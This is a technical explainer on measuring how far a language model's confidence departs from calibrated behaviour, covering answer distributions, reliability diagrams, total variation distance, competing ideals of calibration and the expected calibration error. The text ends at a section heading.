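# Measuring how far a model's answers are from calibrated behaviour at each confidence level

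## What is compared when a model's answers are set against calibrated behaviour?

Calibration is how closely the confidence behind a set of predictions matches the share of them that turn out right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) repeats an estimate that researchers have worked on calibration for three-quarters of a century, and counts 82 major ways of measuring it, with about ten new ones a year since 2017.

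Measuring a large language model's calibration means checking whether its answers at 95% confidence are right more often than those at 70%, and by the right amount. This matters because people and software use confidence to decide which answers to accept, check or pass to a human. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one has low confidence in its errors. They also looked through the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

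To measure calibration, an evaluator needs an observed distribution, an ideal distribution to compare it with, and a measure of the distance between the two.

### From a question to an answer distribution

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a two-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.72. The answer distribution is the set of probabilities the model assigns in this way to the possible answers to one question.

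That distribution is easy to read when the whole answer is a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read the probability of each letter. If a model gives A a probability of 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1, those three numbers are its answer distribution. Kadavath and colleagues thought it crucial to show the model the options before it chooses. Without them, the probability of the right answer is split among paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

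Even a one-word answer can be written in several ways. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) had models complete a sentence about the colour of a marble drawn from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. For "red", they added up the probabilities of the word with and without a capital letter and with and without a space before it. They also checked the valid mass, the total probability that a model puts on the answers the task allows. In their colour problems, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (before any training to follow instructions) put only 0.38 of its probability on the two colour words, against 0.80 for the instruction-tuned version. When the valid mass is as low as 0.38, it is hard to tell whether the model is doing the task at all.

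Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all belong to one answer class, a set of wordings that count as the same answer. The probability of the class is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. As *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) notes, that sum runs over an infinite set of strings, so evaluators estimate it by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the replies in each class. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled replies at temperature 1, which leaves the model's computed token probabilities unchanged, then used a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer. If seven of ten replies reduce to Paris, two to Rome and one to Berlin, the estimated answer distribution is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

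Repeated asking also works without access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not expose. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) took ten samples per question for this reason. The measured answer distribution depends on how the replies are grouped. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark of short factual questions, asked each question 100 times and grouped the replies by matching their text. This can put two wordings of the same answer into separate groups, making the distribution look flatter than it is.

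### Three sources of a confidence level

The confidence level is the single number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator uses to classify an answer. Occasionally the task determines this number, as in the marble bag example. Otherwise it usually comes from one of three sources.

One source of confidence levels is token probability. In the lettered example above, the model answers A with a confidence level of 0.7. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) obtained such levels by making models reply with one letter and rescaling the probabilities of A, B, C and D to sum to 1.

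Confidence can also be measured by agreement among samples. Nakkiran and colleagues define it as the share of samples in the largest answer class, which is again 0.7 in the Paris example. With ten samples, this share can only change in steps of 0.1. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) splits the samples in two, using one block to pick the most common answer and the other for evaluation. This is a sensible precaution because the most common answer in a small sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample.

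Finally, the evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models by adding to each four-option question a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead let the model answer first, then asked for a number from 0 to 99. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compared asking for a single number with asking for two candidate answers, each with a probability, and with asking for a list of candidates whose probabilities sum to 1. Of these formats, only the list gives a stated answer distribution, since a single confidence of 70 doesn't specify how to divide the remaining 30%.

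These sources can give quite different results for the same models. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. Many instruction-tuned models put almost all the probability on one letter whether or not it was right, and the stated numbers clustered at a few high values, but agreement among ten samples followed accuracy fairly closely. It therefore makes little sense to speak of a model's confidence without naming the source. A stated number is also generated text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

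### Calibration and the reliability diagram

The usual formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who studied image and document classifiers. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | confidence level = c) = c.

If a model is calibrated, 80 out of 100 answers given at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. This condition has to hold at each confidence level separately, because a model that is too confident at one level and too cautious at another can still have an average confidence equal to its average accuracy.

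Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Lane gives the example of a single answer with a confidence of 0.7, which is 0.3 too low if the answer is right and 0.7 too high if it is wrong. Ten answers at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right. Calibrated confidence can still be uninformative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence does not help distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

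Computed confidences rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators group them into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1. They judge whether each answer is right, then compute the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, since the model was right less often than its confidence implied, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

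*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plotted the probabilities that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave to their chosen options on questions from the US medical licensing examination. Where GPT-4's average confidence was 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, which puts the point just under the diagonal. At a similar confidence level, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time, far below the diagonal. Models also differ in the overall shape of their lines. In the diagrams of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 stays close to the diagonal, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's line is nearly flat because its accuracy hardly changes with the confidence it states.

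Guo and colleagues warn that these diagrams do not show how many answers each point represents. A point far from the diagonal may represent half the test or a handful of questions. Lane also distinguishes the diagram from the calibration curve, which is the true accuracy at each confidence level. A finite test can only estimate that curve.

### The deviation and the deviation curve

We can also read the diagram as a comparison of distributions. If a fraction a of the answers at confidence level c are correct, the observed distribution over right and wrong is (a, 1 − a). The ideal distribution is (c, 1 − c), and the deviation at level c is the distance between the two.

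The main distance used here is total variation distance, or TV. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out its equivalent forms, one of which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. With only two outcomes it becomes very simple:

TV = ½ ( |a − c| + |(1 − a) − (1 − c)| ) = |a − c|.

The deviation is the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence, or the vertical distance from a point in the reliability diagram to the diagonal. In the medical example, it is 0.03 for GPT-4 and about 0.4 for GPT-3.5. Plotting the deviation against the confidence level gives the deviation curve, which is zero at every level for a perfectly calibrated model. Because the deviation has no sign, a value of 0.1 may mean overconfidence or underconfidence. For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report a signed average gap.

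The same distance applies to a whole answer distribution when the task determines the correct distribution. In the marble problem, "red" should get 50.2%, but Lovering and colleagues found that gpt-4o gave it 99.7%. If the remainder went to "blue", the deviation is 0.495, close to the largest possible for this bag. Computing this deviation takes only one question and doesn't require judging whether an answer is correct.

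### Two models at three confidence levels

Two hypothetical models, A and B, both give 10% of their answers at 60% confidence, 30% at 80% and 60% at 95%. They differ only in how often they are right.

| Confidence level | Share of answers | A: correct | A: deviation | B: correct | B: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 55% | 0.05 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 30% | 65% | 0.15 | 70% | 0.10 |
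| 95% | 60% | 75% | 0.20 | 90% | 0.05 |

Both models are overconfident at every level. A's deviation curve rises from 0.05 to 0.20 as confidence increases, and B's falls from 0.30 to 0.05. Out of 1,000 questions, A answers 700 correctly and B answers 780, but this difference in accuracy does not show which model is better calibrated.

The answer depends on how the confidence level is used. For a hospital that acts only on answers given at 95% confidence, B is off by 5 percentage points and A by 20. A user who treats the 60% answers as slightly better than even bets would do reasonably well with A, but with B would be wrong more often than right. B has the largest deviation in the table, while A's largest deviation is at the confidence level where most of its answers fall.

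### The choices behind every score

Any score that ranks A against B rests on four choices: the ideal, the distance, the summary and the estimator.

In the table, the ideal is that a fraction c of the answers at confidence level c are correct. Stricter ideals also specify how the remaining probability should be spread over the other answers. The distance used is TV, which counts a gap of 0.20 as exactly twice as bad as one of 0.10, while other distances penalise large gaps more heavily. The table does not yet combine the three deviations into a single number. An evaluator might average them, weighting each by the share of answers at its level, as the widely used expected calibration error (ECE) does, or might report only the largest.

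The estimator is the procedure that turns a finite set of answers into these percentages. The table treats the percentages as exactly known, but real tests have to estimate them from a limited number of answers. ConfidenceBench has 200 questions. In one run of a test that size, A would give 20 answers at 60% confidence, and 11 of them would be correct. One more correct answer would raise its accuracy at that level from 55% to 60% and reduce the deviation from 0.05 to zero.

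## Which distribution counts as ideal at a given confidence level?

The choice of ideal comes before the other three choices, because a model can match one ideal exactly and be far from another. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to one answer. Depending on the task, an evaluator might expect the model to give that answer 70% of the time, to be right on 70% of the answers it assigns that probability, or to give that answer every time. Researchers use five main ideals, which differ in where the correct numbers come from.

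| Ideal | Source of the correct numbers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Known chances | The text of the task | Answers follow the stated probabilities |
| Correctness | Results over many questions | A fraction c of the answers at level c are correct |
| Generative calibration | Frequencies in natural text | Statements the model generates with probability z have an average probability of z in natural text |
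| Human labels | The votes of annotators | The model's probabilities match the split of the votes |
| Abstention | The payoffs for right, wrong and no answer | The model answers above a threshold and abstains below it |

### Known chances

In a known-chance task, the ideal distribution matches the probabilities that the text implies. Lovering and colleagues define a calibrated model as one that gives the allowed answers probabilities in the same proportions as the implied chances p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. For a draw from a bag with 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of another, the ideal probabilities are 0.34 and 0.66. Another of their tasks is to pick a whole number uniformly from 2 (included) to 5 (excluded), so the ideal is one third each on 2, 3 and 4. These proportions do not determine the valid mass, which evaluators check separately.

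The ideal can be calculated even when the text does not state the probability. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, built true/false items about a proposition whose exact probability follows from the wording. Some items state the probability, some give counts, and others require Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For example, one box might hold three red marbles and one blue, and a second box one red and three blue. If someone picks a box at random and draws a red marble, the probability that it came from the first box is 0.75, which is the ideal. Porcedda wrote 92 problems in 365 versions, as prose, tables, counts or ratios, and the ideal is the same for every version of a problem.

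A deviation is harder to interpret when the ideal probability is harder to calculate. A model that gives 0.5 in the two-box problem may have failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly but still be able to match a probability once it has one. Lovering and colleagues accept that calibration in their tasks depends partly on mathematical ability, though their problems need little more than a ratio.

### Should a model answer in proportion to its beliefs?

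Lovering and colleagues call the known-chance ideal a normative assumption, and there is a serious objection to it. Take a question with two options, where A has a 70% chance of being right and B has 30%. A model that answers in proportion picks A 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases. It picks B the other 30% of the time and is right in 30% of those. Its overall accuracy is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

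A model that always picks A is right 70% of the time. Answering in proportion costs 12 percentage points of accuracy and gains nothing.

If there are two possible answers and the favourite has probability c, proportional answering is right with probability c² + (1 − c)². Always giving the favourite is right with probability c, so proportional answering lowers accuracy by (1 − c)(2c − 1).

| Chance of the favourite | Accuracy in proportion | Accuracy always choosing the favourite | Loss (points) |
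|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 8 |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 12 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 4.5 |

The loss peaks at 12.5 points when the favourite has a 75% chance. No other mixture is more accurate than always picking the favourite, because a mixture's accuracy is an average of the options' chances and cannot exceed the largest of them. Yet if the evaluator compares each model's distribution of answers with (0.7, 0.3), the model that always picks A has a deviation of 0.3, while the less accurate model has a deviation of zero.

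The standard reply separates the probabilities a model reports from the choice it makes. Porcedda sets out the usual decision rule, which weights the value of each action's possible outcomes by their probabilities, adds up the results and selects the action with the highest total. This rule requires accurate probabilities for every outcome but selects a single action, which is always the most probable answer if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. On this view, the ideal distribution is (0.7, 0.3) for the reported probabilities and (1, 0) for the answers.

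Language models make this separation hard to see because the same token probabilities can serve both purposes. When the answer is a single token, sampling at temperature 1 produces proportional answers, and always taking the most probable token produces the favourite. A model with 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B supports either use, but one that puts 99.7% on red for a nearly even bag doesn't, because its output no longer contains the near-even odds. This is a good reason to want proportional token probabilities even where nobody wants proportional answers. The same reason doesn't apply to answer distributions that an evaluator estimates by asking repeatedly, because ten identical replies may come from a model that is certain or from one that is 70% sure and sensibly picks the favourite each time.

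In some cases the answers themselves should also vary, most clearly in simulation. A user who asks for a roll of a loaded die, or for a story in which someone draws a marble, wants results that vary as real ones would. No single answer is correct, so varying the answers doesn't reduce accuracy. The ideal distribution depends heavily on the exact request. For the bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, a model should answer "red" every time when asked which colour is more likely, "50.3%" when asked for the chance of red, and "red" about half the time when asked for a draw.

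Choosing fairly among equally good options is another such case. The table shows no loss from varying the answer, and always giving the same one can harm other people. Lovering and colleagues imagine a city with hundreds of equally good restaurants, where a model recommends the same one to everybody, perhaps because of its name. No user is worse off, and no single conversation would reveal the problem, but over many conversations the other restaurants lose customers for no good reason. The same concern applies to repeated recommendations of films, colleges or job candidates.

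The argument is weaker when the options are close but unequal. A model being 70% sure that one candidate is the best for a job is no reason for it to recommend someone else to 30% of employers. An employer or platform may value variety for its own sake, but then the right mix depends on how much they value it, and there is no particular reason for it to be 70 to 30.

Proportional answering is wrong when a question has one right answer and somebody will act on the reply. A doctor who is 70% sure of one diagnosis should give it to every identical patient and say that she is 70% sure, rather than give three in ten the other diagnosis. Lovering and colleagues mention medical uses as a reason to care about calibration, but these uses need accurate probabilities, not varied diagnoses. They also note that faithful calibration is not always desirable, and set aside non-literal language such as hyperbole.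 The models they tested did not come close to proportional probabilities.

### Correct answers, and what happens to the rest

For most questions, an evaluator knows only which answer is right, so the ideal is ordinary calibration, where accuracy equals confidence. The objection about favourites does not apply here, because a model that always picks A, reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time has a deviation of zero.

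The correctness ideal fixes only the split between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is 70% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra. It might divide the remaining 30% as 28% for Sydney and 1% each for Melbourne and Perth, or give 10% to each of the three. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.18, but the correctness ideal treats them as identical. To get a full ideal distribution, an evaluator has to assume how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers.

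The simplest assumption is that the wrong answers share the remaining probability equally, which is reasonable when nothing distinguishes one from another. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse such a case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where every option is equally likely to be correct and there is no pattern to learn. Their example is a person's birthday. If a model gives one date a probability of 0.7, equal sharing puts about 0.0008 on each of the other 364. The assumption is much less convincing for the capital of Australia, because a model would score worse for finding Sydney more plausible than Perth.

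An evaluator with enough data can avoid the assumption and check the whole distribution against results. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) does this by grouping predictions into bins and measuring the total variation distance (TV) between the predicted distribution and the distribution of outcomes in each bin. On all the questions where a model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to its first, second and third choices, those choices should ideally be right 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. If the second and third are each right 15% of the time instead, the model passes a test of its top answer, but the TV for the full distribution is 0.05.

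Porcedda criticises tests of the top answer because they leave open whether the other probabilities are calibrated. Those probabilities matter, for example, to a doctor deciding whether a second illness is unlikely enough to rule out. But testing the full distribution takes more data. With four options and probabilities rounded to tenths, there are 286 possible answer distributions but only eight possible levels for the top answer. Most tests of language models therefore check only the top answer.

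### Generative calibration

A model that writes freely, without a question to answer, needs a different ideal, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* provides. The paper starts with a finite set Y of statements, each true or false, and treats all wordings of a statement as the same. Let p(y) be the probability that a document from the natural text the model trains on contains statement y, and g(y) the probability that the model generates it. To simplify the mathematics, the paper assumes that each document contains at most one statement and that the training text contains no falsehoods.

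The definition has two steps. First, divide Y into groups and replace the true probability of each statement with the average for its group. For a division Π and a statement y in group B, this gives

p^Π(y) = p(B) / |B|,

where p(B) is the total true probability of the group and |B| is the number of statements in it. Second, call the model calibrated if g = p^Π for some division Π. An equivalent condition is easier to interpret. Take all the statements to which the model gives the same probability z. Their average true probability must also be z:

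E[ p(y) | g(y) = z ] = z for every z that the model uses.

The miscalibration is the TV between the model's distribution and the averaged truth, with statements grouped by the probability the model gives them:

Mis(g, p) = ½ Σ_B Σ_(y in B) | p(B)/|B| − g(y) |.

The following hypothetical example has four statements, the last of which is false and never appears in natural text.

| Statement | Natural text | Model C | Model D | Model E |
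|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 4 (false) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated. It gives 0.4 to statements 1 and 2, whose true probabilities average 0.4, and 0.1 to statements 3 and 4, whose true probabilities average 0.1. Model D is also perfectly calibrated, although it gives every statement the same probability. Model E is miscalibrated because it gives statement 1 too much probability and the others too little. Generative calibration therefore does not define a single ideal distribution, since many distributions satisfy it, from an exact copy of natural text to one that contains no information about the statements.

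In a realistic set, few statements share exactly the same probability, so the definition also has a binned version. It sorts the statements by g(y) and divides them into b bins that each hold roughly 1/b of the model's total probability. It then averages the true probabilities p within each bin and defines miscalibration as the TV between these averages and g. Too few bins can make a calibrated model appear miscalibrated. With a single bin, a model that exactly copied the natural text in the table would score 0.3, because the averaged true probability would be 0.25 for every statement. An alternative version compares only the total probability of each bin under p and g. With too few bins, this version can hide real miscalibration, since every model scores zero when there is a single bin.

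Here, the probability z is how often a statement occurs, not how likely it is to be true. A well-known fact may have a probability of one in a million because there are so many other things to write about. A model can therefore be calibrated in the generative sense and still produce falsehoods, like model C, which generates the false statement 10% of the time.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* argues that such errors are unavoidable for some kinds of fact, such as what a particular person had for lunch, where and why. When someone types a sentence about this on a phone, it helps if the software predicts "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", but if a model makes up the whole sentence, it will almost certainly be false. Arbitrary facts like these follow no pattern and have far more false versions than true ones. For such facts, the paper proves that the rate at which a calibrated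 model generates falsehoods is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If half of the lunch posts in that text appear only once, at least about half of the model's own lunch statements will be false.

A generative deviation of zero is ideal for a model whose job is to predict text, but it is not what a user wants from factual writing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, yet must be badly calibrated by this measure.

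Kalai and colleagues also explain why training on text pushes models towards calibration. They use a simpler measure, which takes all the strings to which the model gives a probability above a single threshold and compares their share of natural text with their share of the model's output. If the shares are 60% and 50%, then slightly raising the probability of all those strings, and rescaling so that the probabilities still sum to 1, would make the model better at predicting the text. Once training has reached an optimum, no such improvement remains, so the two shares must be equal. This requirement is weak, like checking a weather forecaster only on the days when she gave more than a 50% chance of rain. The statistician Philip Dawid's 1982 definition requires a match at every level of her forecasts.

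Because a statement has countless wordings, generative calibration is easier to measure in artificial tests where each fact has one fixed wording.

### Human labels

Some questions have no single right answer because people disagree about them. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) studied two such tasks: detecting hate speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Datasets for these tasks usually treat the majority vote of a few annotators as the truth. The alternative is to take the distribution of votes as the ideal. If 60 of 100 people call a post hateful, the majority label is "hateful" and the distribution is (0.6, 0.4). A model that gives "hateful" a probability of 0.95 agrees with the majority but deviates from the distribution by 0.35.

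Each item has its own ideal distribution under this approach, so the evaluator doesn't need to group answers by confidence level. The probability also has a different meaning. A confidence of 0.6 in a birthday reflects missing knowledge, which looking up the date would supply. The 0.6 for a disputed post describes the population of readers, so a model that knew everything about them should still give 0.6.

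The main practical problem is having too few annotators. With three votes, the share for one label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true share is 0.6, the typical error of an estimate is about 0.22 with five votes and 0.05 with 100. For the sentence task, Khurana and colleagues could use a dataset with 100 labels per item. Their hate speech data had only one to five, so they smoothed the votes with a softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each vote count and divides by the total. A unanimous vote of three to nil becomes roughly 0.95 against 0.05. Part of the measured deviation therefore depends on how the evaluator smoothed the ideal distribution.

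The result also depends on who the annotators are. Khurana and colleagues object to majority votes partly because they erase minority views, but a distribution of votes includes those views only if some of the annotators hold them. The distribution also counts careless mistakes as genuine disagreement.

In their own method, a separate small model estimates the crowd's distribution for each new item. The main model answers if its own distribution is close to that estimate and abstains otherwise. They tried TV and two other distances for this comparison.

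### When to answer and when to abstain

Where a model may decline to answer, the ideal depends on the payoffs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer is correct with probability q, the expected score from answering is

q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L.

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

q > L / (1 + L).

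The model should answer when its confidence is above this threshold and abstain when it is below. At the threshold itself, both choices have the same expected score. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9.

The formula also works in reverse. For a desired threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose stating both numbers in the instructions of every test, so that a model can adjust its behaviour to them. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their own formula gives 3.)

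Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the general rule for any three payoffs, which he credits to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow:

t = (R_abstain − R_wrong) / (R_right − R_wrong).

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. The confidence threshold for answering is then zero, so a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues proved that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, which they found in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined.

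Only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter, so multiplying all three by the same positive number does not change the threshold. The penalty t/(1 − t) is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 but 99 at 0.99, and such large penalties destabilise training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore scales down all the rewards together at high thresholds, which keeps the ideal the same.

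He et al. show that if a model knows its true chance of being right and follows the rule exactly, its accuracy on the questions it answers is at least the threshold t, and usually higher. Consider a perfectly calibrated model with the confidence levels used for models A and B: 10% of its answers at 0.6, 30% at 0.8 and 60% at 0.95. With a threshold of 0.75, it abstains on the first group and is right on 90% of the rest. An evaluator who expected 75% accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model was too cautious.

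The rule also fails if the confidence is wrong. Ravikumar compares a model that is always 95% confident and right 70% of the time with one that is always 50% confident and right half the time. At a threshold of 0.9, the overconfident model answers everything and averages 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2 points per question. The calibrated model knows less, but it abstains and scores zero. Porcedda gives an example in which miscalibration reverses a decision. An automated system must treat a claim as true, treat it as false or pass it to a human. The penalty is 100 for an error and 45 for passing the claim on, so the system should act only if it is more than 55% sure that the claim is true or more than 55% sure that it is false. It reports a probability of 0.632 that the claim is true, so it should treat the claim as true. Porcedda's correction for the model's bias lowers this probability to 0.400, so the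 system should instead treat the claim as false.

The ideal distribution over answering and abstaining is (1, 0) when confidence is above the threshold and (0, 1) when it is below. The deviation is therefore the share of questions on which the model abstains when it should answer, or answers when it should abstain. This measure counts all such mistakes equally, although some lose more expected points than others. With a threshold of 0.75, abstaining loses an expected 0.04 points at a confidence of 0.76 and 0.80 points at 0.95, but both count as a deviation of 1.

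Actual models do not show a clean step. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a smooth curve to the abstentions of Google's open-weight model Gemma 27B and estimated its natural threshold at 38.6% confidence when the instructions specified none. Comparing that with an ideal step would require knowing which payoffs the model should have assumed. If errors and abstentions both score zero, it should never have abstained, but if an error loses as many points as a correct answer earns, it should have abstained far more often.

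## What does total variation distance measure at one confidence level?

Total variation distance (TV) is easiest to calculate as half the sum of the absolute differences, but it is hard to tell from this formula what a value of 0.20 means in practice. Two equivalent definitions are easier to interpret.

Suppose a bag holds seven red marbles, one blue, one green and one white, and a model has to complete a sentence about the colour of a marble drawn at random. The ideal distribution gives red a probability of 0.70 and each other colour 0.10. The model gives red 0.90, blue 0.10, and green and white 0.

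| Answer | Ideal | Model | Difference | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| Blue | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Green | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| White | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

### Three definitions of the same distance

Write P for the ideal distribution and Q for the model's. The familiar definition is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)| = ½ (0.20 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20,

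where the sum runs over the answers x. The factor of ½ is there because misplaced probability appears twice in the sum, once on the answer that has too much and once on the answers that have too little.

Another definition uses events. An event is any set of answers, such as "red or blue", and its probability is the total for the answers in it. TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

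TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |Q(E) − P(E)|.

Four colours make 16 events, counting the empty set and the full set. The gap is 0.20 for four of them, including "red" (0.90 against 0.70) and "green or white" (0 against 0.20). It is 0.10 for eight events and zero for the other four.

The two definitions agree because both equal the total surplus on the answers to which the model gives too much probability. Here that is only red, which is 0.20 too high. No event has a larger surplus than the set of these answers, because adding an answer with too little probability would shrink the gap, and so would leaving out an answer with too much. Both distributions sum to 1, so the total shortfall, on green and white together, is also 0.20. The sum of absolute differences counts both the surplus and the shortfall, so half of it is the surplus.

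In the remaining definition, we draw one answer from each distribution and can link the two draws in any way that leaves each distribution unchanged. TV is the lowest probability with which the two answers can differ. For the marbles, we can achieve this minimum by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets and letting it determine both answers.

| Tickets | Answer from the ideal | Answer from the model |
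|---|---|---|
| 1–70 | Red | Red |
| 71–80 | Blue | Blue |
| 81–90 | Green | Red |
| 91–100 | White | Red |

The ideal column has the required 70 reds and ten of each other colour, and the model column has the required 90 reds and ten blues. The answers differ on 20 tickets. No arrangement gives fewer differences, because the columns can match on red for at most 70 tickets, on blue for at most ten, and on green or white for none. The greatest possible agreement is therefore the sum of the smaller probability for each colour, 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is the model's surplus on red, so this definition agrees with the other two.

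The two draws must be linked for their disagreement rate to equal the TV. *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling* (Valiant and Wootters, 2025) pairs a fair coin with one that lands heads 60% of the time so that the two differ on one toss in ten, which equals their TV. The formula in Levin's *Coupling* shows that the same coins differ half the time if tossed independently. An evaluator who samples the model and the ideal independently and counts disagreements will therefore overestimate the distance. In the marble example, answers sampled this way would disagree 36% of the time. Even a model that matched the ideal exactly would disagree with an independent draw from it 48% of the time.

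TV is 0 only when two distributions are identical, and 1 only when they have no answer in common. It also counts any probability that a model puts on answers the task does not allow. In the marble problems of Lovering and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B put only 0.38 of its probability on the two valid colours, a total called its valid mass. The ideal distribution puts all its probability on those colours, so the model's TV from the ideal was at least 0.62, however it split the 0.38 between them. Rescaling the two colour probabilities to sum to 1 before computing TV removes this part of the distance, which is a good reason to report the valid mass as well.

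### What a distance of 0.20 guarantees

If the TV is 0.20, the model's probability for any event is off by at most 20 percentage points, even if the evaluator never tested that event. The error may be smaller for many events. In the marble example, the model's probability is exactly right for blue and 10 points too low for green.

There is a similar guarantee for decisions. Suppose an action pays f(x) when the answer turns out to be x, and every payoff is between 0 and 1. Then its expected value under the model is within 0.20 of its expected value under the ideal:

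| Σ Q(x) f(x) − Σ P(x) f(x) | ≤ TV(P, Q).

On 80 of the 100 tickets, the two answers are the same, so the payoffs are too. On the other 20, the payoffs differ by at most 1. The average difference is therefore at most 0.20.

A bet that pays 1 on red and nothing otherwise reaches this limit, because its expected payoff is 0.90 under the model but actually 0.70. If the alternative is a certain payoff of 0.80, someone who trusts the model will take the bet and get 0.10 less on average. When there are several actions, the one that looks best under the model can have an expected payoff at most twice the TV, or 0.40 here, below that of the best action, because the model might overestimate the chosen action by 0.20 and underestimate the best one by 0.20.

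The guarantee weakens as the range of payoffs grows, so even a small TV can allow a large error when one unlikely answer has a very bad outcome. Suppose a white marble loses the player 99 points and any other colour wins 1. The model gives white no probability, so the gamble's expected value under the model is 1 point. The true expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9. The range of payoffs is now 100, so a TV of 0.20 allows an error of up to 20 points, and the actual error is 10.

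### Right and wrong answers, and the expected calibration error

When the only outcomes are right and wrong, total variation distance is the gap between accuracy and confidence, because the gap is the same size for both outcomes.

Averaging these deviations, with each level weighted by its share of the answers, gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of answers at level c) × |accuracy at level c − c|.

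The ECE that Guo and colleagues made popular is therefore an average TV for two outcomes, right and wrong, as *Evaluating model calibration in classification* points out. With binned answers, c is the average confidence in the bin.

In terms of paired draws, the ECE is the smallest share of answers that would have to switch between right and wrong to make the results perfectly calibrated. Model B from the earlier comparison answers 1,000 questions. At 60% confidence, it gets 30 out of 100 right, where perfect calibration would require 60. At 80%, it gets 210 out of 300 right instead of 240, and at 95%, it gets 540 out of 600 right instead of 570. So 30 answers would have to switch at each level, or 90 in total, which gives an ECE of 0.09.

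### The top answer and the whole distribution

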